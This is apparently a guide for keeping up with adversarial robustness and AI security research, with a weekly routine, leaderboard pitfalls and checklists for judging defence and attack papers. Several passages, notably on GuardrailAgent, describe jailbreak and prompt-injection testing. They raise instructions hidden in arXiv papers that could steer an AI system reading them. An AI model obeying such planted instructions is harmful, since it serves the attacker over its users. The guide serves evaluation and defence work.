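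ATLAS is a public catalogue of attack techniques and case studies run by MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Talluri (2026) notes in *AUTO-ART* that version 5.3.0 of ATLAS includes cases of malicious agents and compromised MCP servers, which are programs that connect a language model to outside tools. These cases are more useful to an engineer than another benchmark score because they show what an attacker had access to at each step.

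Citation alerts are probably the most underrated tool for following new results. Services such as Google Scholar send an email when a new paper cites a chosen one. A team that breaks a defence will almost always cite the paper that proposed it, so setting an alert for each defence a reader relies on is an easy way to find out if it has been broken. Alerts also help with natural shift, which is harder to follow by keyword because papers variously call it "distribution shift", "domain generalisation" or "out-of-distribution". New work on the subject often cites WILDS, ImageNet-C or Taori and colleagues' study of 204 models. Readers can also set author alerts, which report a researcher's new papers, and people who retest other teams' defences are good ones to follow.

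Researchers' blogs sometimes give background that a paper leaves out. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, mentions that four people broke the thirteen defences in the 2020 study of adaptive attacks in two months, or less than five days of calendar time per defence. This helps readers judge how hard a new defence's developers should have tried to break it. Newsletters often cover new models and incidents within days, but they are less reliable for learning which claims no longer hold, because a defence's failure a year later is less newsworthy than its launch.

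### How a leaderboard goes stale

For years, Papers with Code was the usual place to look up the best score on a benchmark, with over 1,500 leaderboards according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Its owner, Meta, closed it on 24 or 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The old data remain public, but nobody maintains them. An engineer at Hugging Face reused the name for a new site in May 2026. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, counted about 3,000 results and said that AI adds the labels and scores when somebody submits a paper. The new site began with models from one popular software library, so a defence may be missing only because nobody has added it yet.

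CodeSOTA presents itself as the replacement for live scores. In spring 2026, CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness* listed three results for the standard CIFAR-10 test, and the benchmark's own page had quite different ones:

| Place | CodeSOTA | RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.1% | 73.71% |
| Second | 70.7% | 73.10% |
| Third | 66.1% | 71.59% |

CodeSOTA's three results ranked fourth, fifth and twelfth on RobustBench. CodeSOTA missed the record, which Bartoldson and colleagues had published at ICML in 2024. It also dated all three results 2026, although the model names beside them included the years 2021 and 2023. A reader would reasonably have concluded that 71.1% was this year's record, when it was a 2023 result that others had beaten in 2024. By late May, the site's detailed page, *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, showed a database error and no results.

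Another secondary table is wrong in the opposite direction. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* gives 82.6% for a method called Stochastic-LWTA, which would beat the RobustBench record by almost nine points. But the method makes random choices when it classifies a picture, and RobustBench generally accepts only defences that meet three conditions:

1. The gradient with respect to the input is generally not zero.
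2. The same input always gives the same result, with no randomness.
3. The model doesn't run an optimisation of its own each time it classifies something.

Defences that break these rules often only mask their gradients. The rules let RobustBench use one standard test, but they exclude some defences. So 82.6% and 73.71% aren't directly comparable, and a method may be missing from RobustBench only because it was ineligible.

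Original sources can also become outdated. RobustBench's introduction still gives the size of the field as more than 3,000 papers, less than a quarter of the number on Carlini's list. RobustBench also has no entries after 2024, and its first-place result is only the best that anyone has submitted, so a better one could exist elsewhere.

### Surveys, preprints and invented references

A good survey can save weeks of reading, but AI has made bad ones easy to produce. arXiv told 404 Media and other outlets that it was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month". Since October 2025, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025), arXiv has required proof that computer science surveys and position papers have passed peer review at a journal or conference. The Decoder reports that arXiv calls this a change of practice because it never officially accepted such papers, though its moderators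 had let some in at their discretion.

The rule keeps many thin surveys off arXiv, but it also delays some good position papers. Rando and colleagues' paper, for example, circulated for more than a year before ICML accepted it, and under the new rule arXiv readers might have had to wait for that acceptance. Ordinary research papers are exempt, so a preprint that presents a new attack or defence still needs no peer review.

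Even good surveys give a lopsided view of some subjects. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted the attack and defence papers that surveys cite. A 2023 survey on privacy cites 45 attack papers and 6 defence papers, while a survey on certified robustness from the same year cites 19 and 162. Someone who read only the privacy survey might think hardly anyone works on defences.

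AI assistants can search this literature quickly if they have a search tool and use it. A chatbot without one tends to produce references that look right but aren't. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 language models on 375,440 references and found invented ones across models and subjects. It also checked 56,381 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at leading AI and security venues. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, reports that about 600 of these papers (1.07%) contained invalid or invented references.

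Dedicated research assistants such as Elicit, Consensus and Undermind first retrieve real papers from an index and label them. A language model then writes an answer using the labels, and ordinary code can check that every label belongs to a retrieved paper. Tay ran 100 references from Consensus and Undermind through a checking service, which matched 93 and flagged seven. Those seven were also real papers, but their references had errors such as a wrong year or a missing identifier. Although none of the 100 references was invented, the true rate of invented references could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, which is far better than the rate for an unaided chatbot.

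Checking that a cited paper exists doesn't show that it supports the sentence citing it. Even an accurate summary can mislead. An AI assistant could correctly describe one of the 2018 defences that relied on masked gradients, cite the right paper and report its high score, without mentioning that the defence failed within months. After any such answer, it helps to ask which later papers attacked the method and then read them.

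arXiv now also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) gives citations to non-existent papers as an example. This should discourage careless authors, but it doesn't help with a plausible paper whose experiments were weak.

### A routine of two hours a week

The routine below takes about 90 hours a year, or a little under two hours a week. The times are suggestions, and most people will want to change them.

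**The weekly scan takes 30 minutes.** Waseda's list gains about 55 papers a week. Reading the titles takes five minutes, which leaves time for eight or ten abstracts. The page sorts each month's papers by score instead of date, but saving a copy each week and comparing it with the previous one shows which papers are new. The rest of the time goes to citation alerts. The scan should add at most one or two papers to a reading folder, and often none.

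**Every month**, the reader spends four hours on three papers from the folder. The first ten minutes on each are for finding the threat model, the strongest attack and the main results. If any of these is missing, the reader replaces the paper. Readers usually learn more from papers that retest old methods than from papers that propose new ones. In August 2026, one title on Waseda's list described a re-evaluation of jailbreaks with the same number of queries for each, and another described an audit of defences that screen users' messages. The two papers scored 69% and 59%, so a reader who looked only at the top of the list would have missed both.

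You can catch up on new results by spending half a day on them after each major conference. Four conferences a year is enough, for example ICLR, ICML, USENIX Security and NeurIPS. You can search the programme for the names of defences and attacks you have already read about. If you read a preprint earlier in the year, it is useful to compare its figures with those in the final version, since reviewers may have asked for a stronger test. This is also a good time to check for a new edition of NIST's taxonomy or a new version of ATLAS.

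Software can do part of the scan. For GuardrailAgent, a defence against jailbreaks, a language model regularly searched arXiv through its official API for papers containing both "large language model" and "jailbreak", then read each paper and stored the major attacks. A reader could do the same with other keywords. The search will still miss papers that use different words, and somebody has to check the model's summaries.

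### A checklist for defence papers

In the slides of a 2019 keynote, Carlini urged researchers to use meaningful threat models, compute worst-case robustness, compare their work with earlier work and sanity-check their conclusions. With later lessons added, that becomes six questions:

1. What does the attacker know, what can they change, and how many tries do they get?
2. Did anyone design an attack for this particular defence and keep improving it?
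3. How did the undefended model do in the same test?
4. What does the defence cost in ordinary accuracy, refused harmless requests or computing time?
5. If the defence makes random choices, did the testers run each attack enough times?
6. What happens under a kind of change that the developers didn't prepare for?

The fifth question is easy to overlook. If an altered picture fools a randomised defence on 10% of runs, a tester who tries it once will usually record a failed attack, but someone who can submit it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. Talluri suggests at least 50 random draws, and gives the example of diffusion-based purification, which uses an image generator to clean each picture before the classifier sees it. The method looked robust until Kassis and colleagues computed its gradients correctly and sampled its randomness properly. Its robustness then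 fell sharply, even in versions that took a majority vote over several runs.

*GuardrailAgent* (November 2026) is a good paper to try the questions on. Its InputAgent component checks users' messages for jailbreaks. To test it against "adaptive adversaries", the developers added text to the end of jailbreak prompts from their own test set. This partly answers the first question, since the attacker here is a user who can lengthen a known jailbreak.

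The second question raises a bigger problem. The added text came from five standard prompt-injection patterns, and unlike the test in *Heads of Security*, this one did not search for wording that gets past InputAgent. Any detection rate it produces therefore applies only to those five known patterns.

On the sixth question, the system learns about new attacks from arXiv, where its simulated search collected papers on methods from prefix injection in July 2023 to character injection in April 2025. It can learn an attack this way only after someone has published it. Almost anyone can submit a paper to arXiv, so an attacker might write one with misleading descriptions or hidden instructions for the system to read. ICML's organisers have already shown that instructions hidden in a paper can influence a language model that reads it. A full threat model for this defence should specify whether the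 attacker may write papers.

Five fixed patterns can't show whether jailbreak detection has become reliable, so a reader who only wants to know that can stop here. A reader considering installing the system should continue to the third and fourth questions, compare its results with the unprotected model's, and weigh them against the number of harmless messages it blocks.

### Checklists for attack and shift papers

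"Making errors in defense evaluations is okay", Carlini told the same audience, but making them in attack evaluations is not. One likely reason is that the next attacker can expose an overrated defence, whereas a false report that a defence is broken may persuade people to abandon it before anyone looks again. For an attack paper, ask:

- Which version of the system did the researchers attack, and did they set up the defence as its developers intended?
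- Did every successful attack stay within the stated limits?
- How many tries, how much computing and how much skilled work did a success take?
- Who decided what counted as a success, and did people check a sample?
- Would a real attacker have an easier way?

Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* has a good example for the last question. Someone who wants to hide a number plate from a traffic camera can put mud on it. An attack with an easier alternative may still reveal something about the model, but it is weak evidence of a new danger.

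A paper on natural shift has no attacker, so the questions are different:

- What changed between training and testing, and did anything else change at the same time?
- Did the training data really contain nothing like the new data?
- How well do ordinary models with the same standard accuracy do on the new data?
- What was the result for the worst group or hospital, as well as the average?
- Is the old correct answer still correct?
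- How many new places did the researchers test?

### A claims log

Notes on individual papers go out of date without anyone noticing. A better habit is to keep a table of *claims*, with one row for each result that the reader might act on or repeat to someone else. These four rows use results from this field:

| Claim | Threat model | Strongest test so far | Date | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
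| MeanSparse reaches 75.28% on CIFAR-10 | Full access, 8/255 per value | An attack adapted to MeanSparse: 73.10% | April 2026 | The adapted attack already has |
| InputAgent detects jailbreaks with injections added | A user who lengthens known jailbreaks | Five fixed patterns | November 2026 | A search that finds wording it misses |
| No hidden instruction works on Opus 5 in a browser | An outsider who controls a web page | 129 scenarios | 2026 | One success |
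| Adversarial training doesn't help with sketches and paintings | No attacker | 11 pairs of models | 2025 | A clear gain across more pairs |

The last column is the most important, and it is best to fill it in when first reading the paper, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result later. The claims also differ in how much evidence it takes to refute them. A single success would refute the claim about Opus 5, but one model that does well on sketches wouldn't refute the claim about adversarial training, because that claim is about an average.

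The first row shows how the log can reveal a pattern. MeanSparse is an add-on for already-trained networks, and RobustBench lists it twice in the CIFAR-10 table and once in the CIFAR-100 table. A stronger attack lowered the three scores by 2.2, 3.1 and 2.5 percentage points, which moved MeanSparse from first place to second on CIFAR-100. The attack runs the real network forwards but replaces its non-smooth step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, much as an attacker could ignore the rounding in a defence that rounds its inputs. When one score falls, it is worth checking other entries that use the same component. Until somebody runs the adapted attack, a new MeanSparse score based only on AutoAttack is best read as a few points too high.

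Each row should give the date somebody last checked the claim and the version of any commercial model involved. One red-team study found that attacks on Fable 5 worked about three times as often after a minor update, so a row that doesn't name the version may describe a model that no longer exists. The reader can recheck or delete rows older than a year.

### Changing the routine for different readers

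An engineer who runs a product should begin by listing the models and defences in it and setting citation alerts for them. The weekly scan can then shrink to 15 minutes, and most theory papers can wait. ATLAS case studies deserve more time, because each one suggests a question about the product, such as whether its agent connects to tools that an outsider could alter. The engineer should spend the time saved on testing. Rerunning a fixed set of old attacks after every model update will catch a defence that has got worse, and the engineer can occasionally pay someone to attempt new attacks. The most valuable rows in the engineer's claims log are those about the company's own system.

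A new researcher needs the history first. Carlini's reading list on evasion attacks orders the papers and marks which are prerequisites for others. It begins with the paper by Biggio and colleagues on evasion at test time and works up to the 2018 work on masked gradients. It was last updated in November 2019, so it leaves out AutoAttack, the thirteen defences broken in 2020 and nearly everything on language models. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 paper and Nasr and colleagues' *The Attacker Moves Second* fill the most important gaps. A new researcher should read a paper every week instead of three a month, and spend a few weeks trying to break a published defence whose code runs. If an attack fails, working out whether the fault lies in the attack or the defence is excellent practice.

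A policy reader can replace the weekly scan with an hour or two a month on NIST's taxonomy, developers' system cards, ATLAS cases and peer-reviewed surveys. Readers can use the checklists without the mathematics, since anyone can ask what the attacker was allowed to do and whether the testers adapted their attack. Before a robustness figure goes into a report or a law, somebody should find it in the original source, record the date and threat model beside it, and look for a test by a team that didn't build the defence. "The model resists 98% of attacks" is useless in a regulation unless the text also specifies which attacks, how many tries each attacker gets and which model version it covers.
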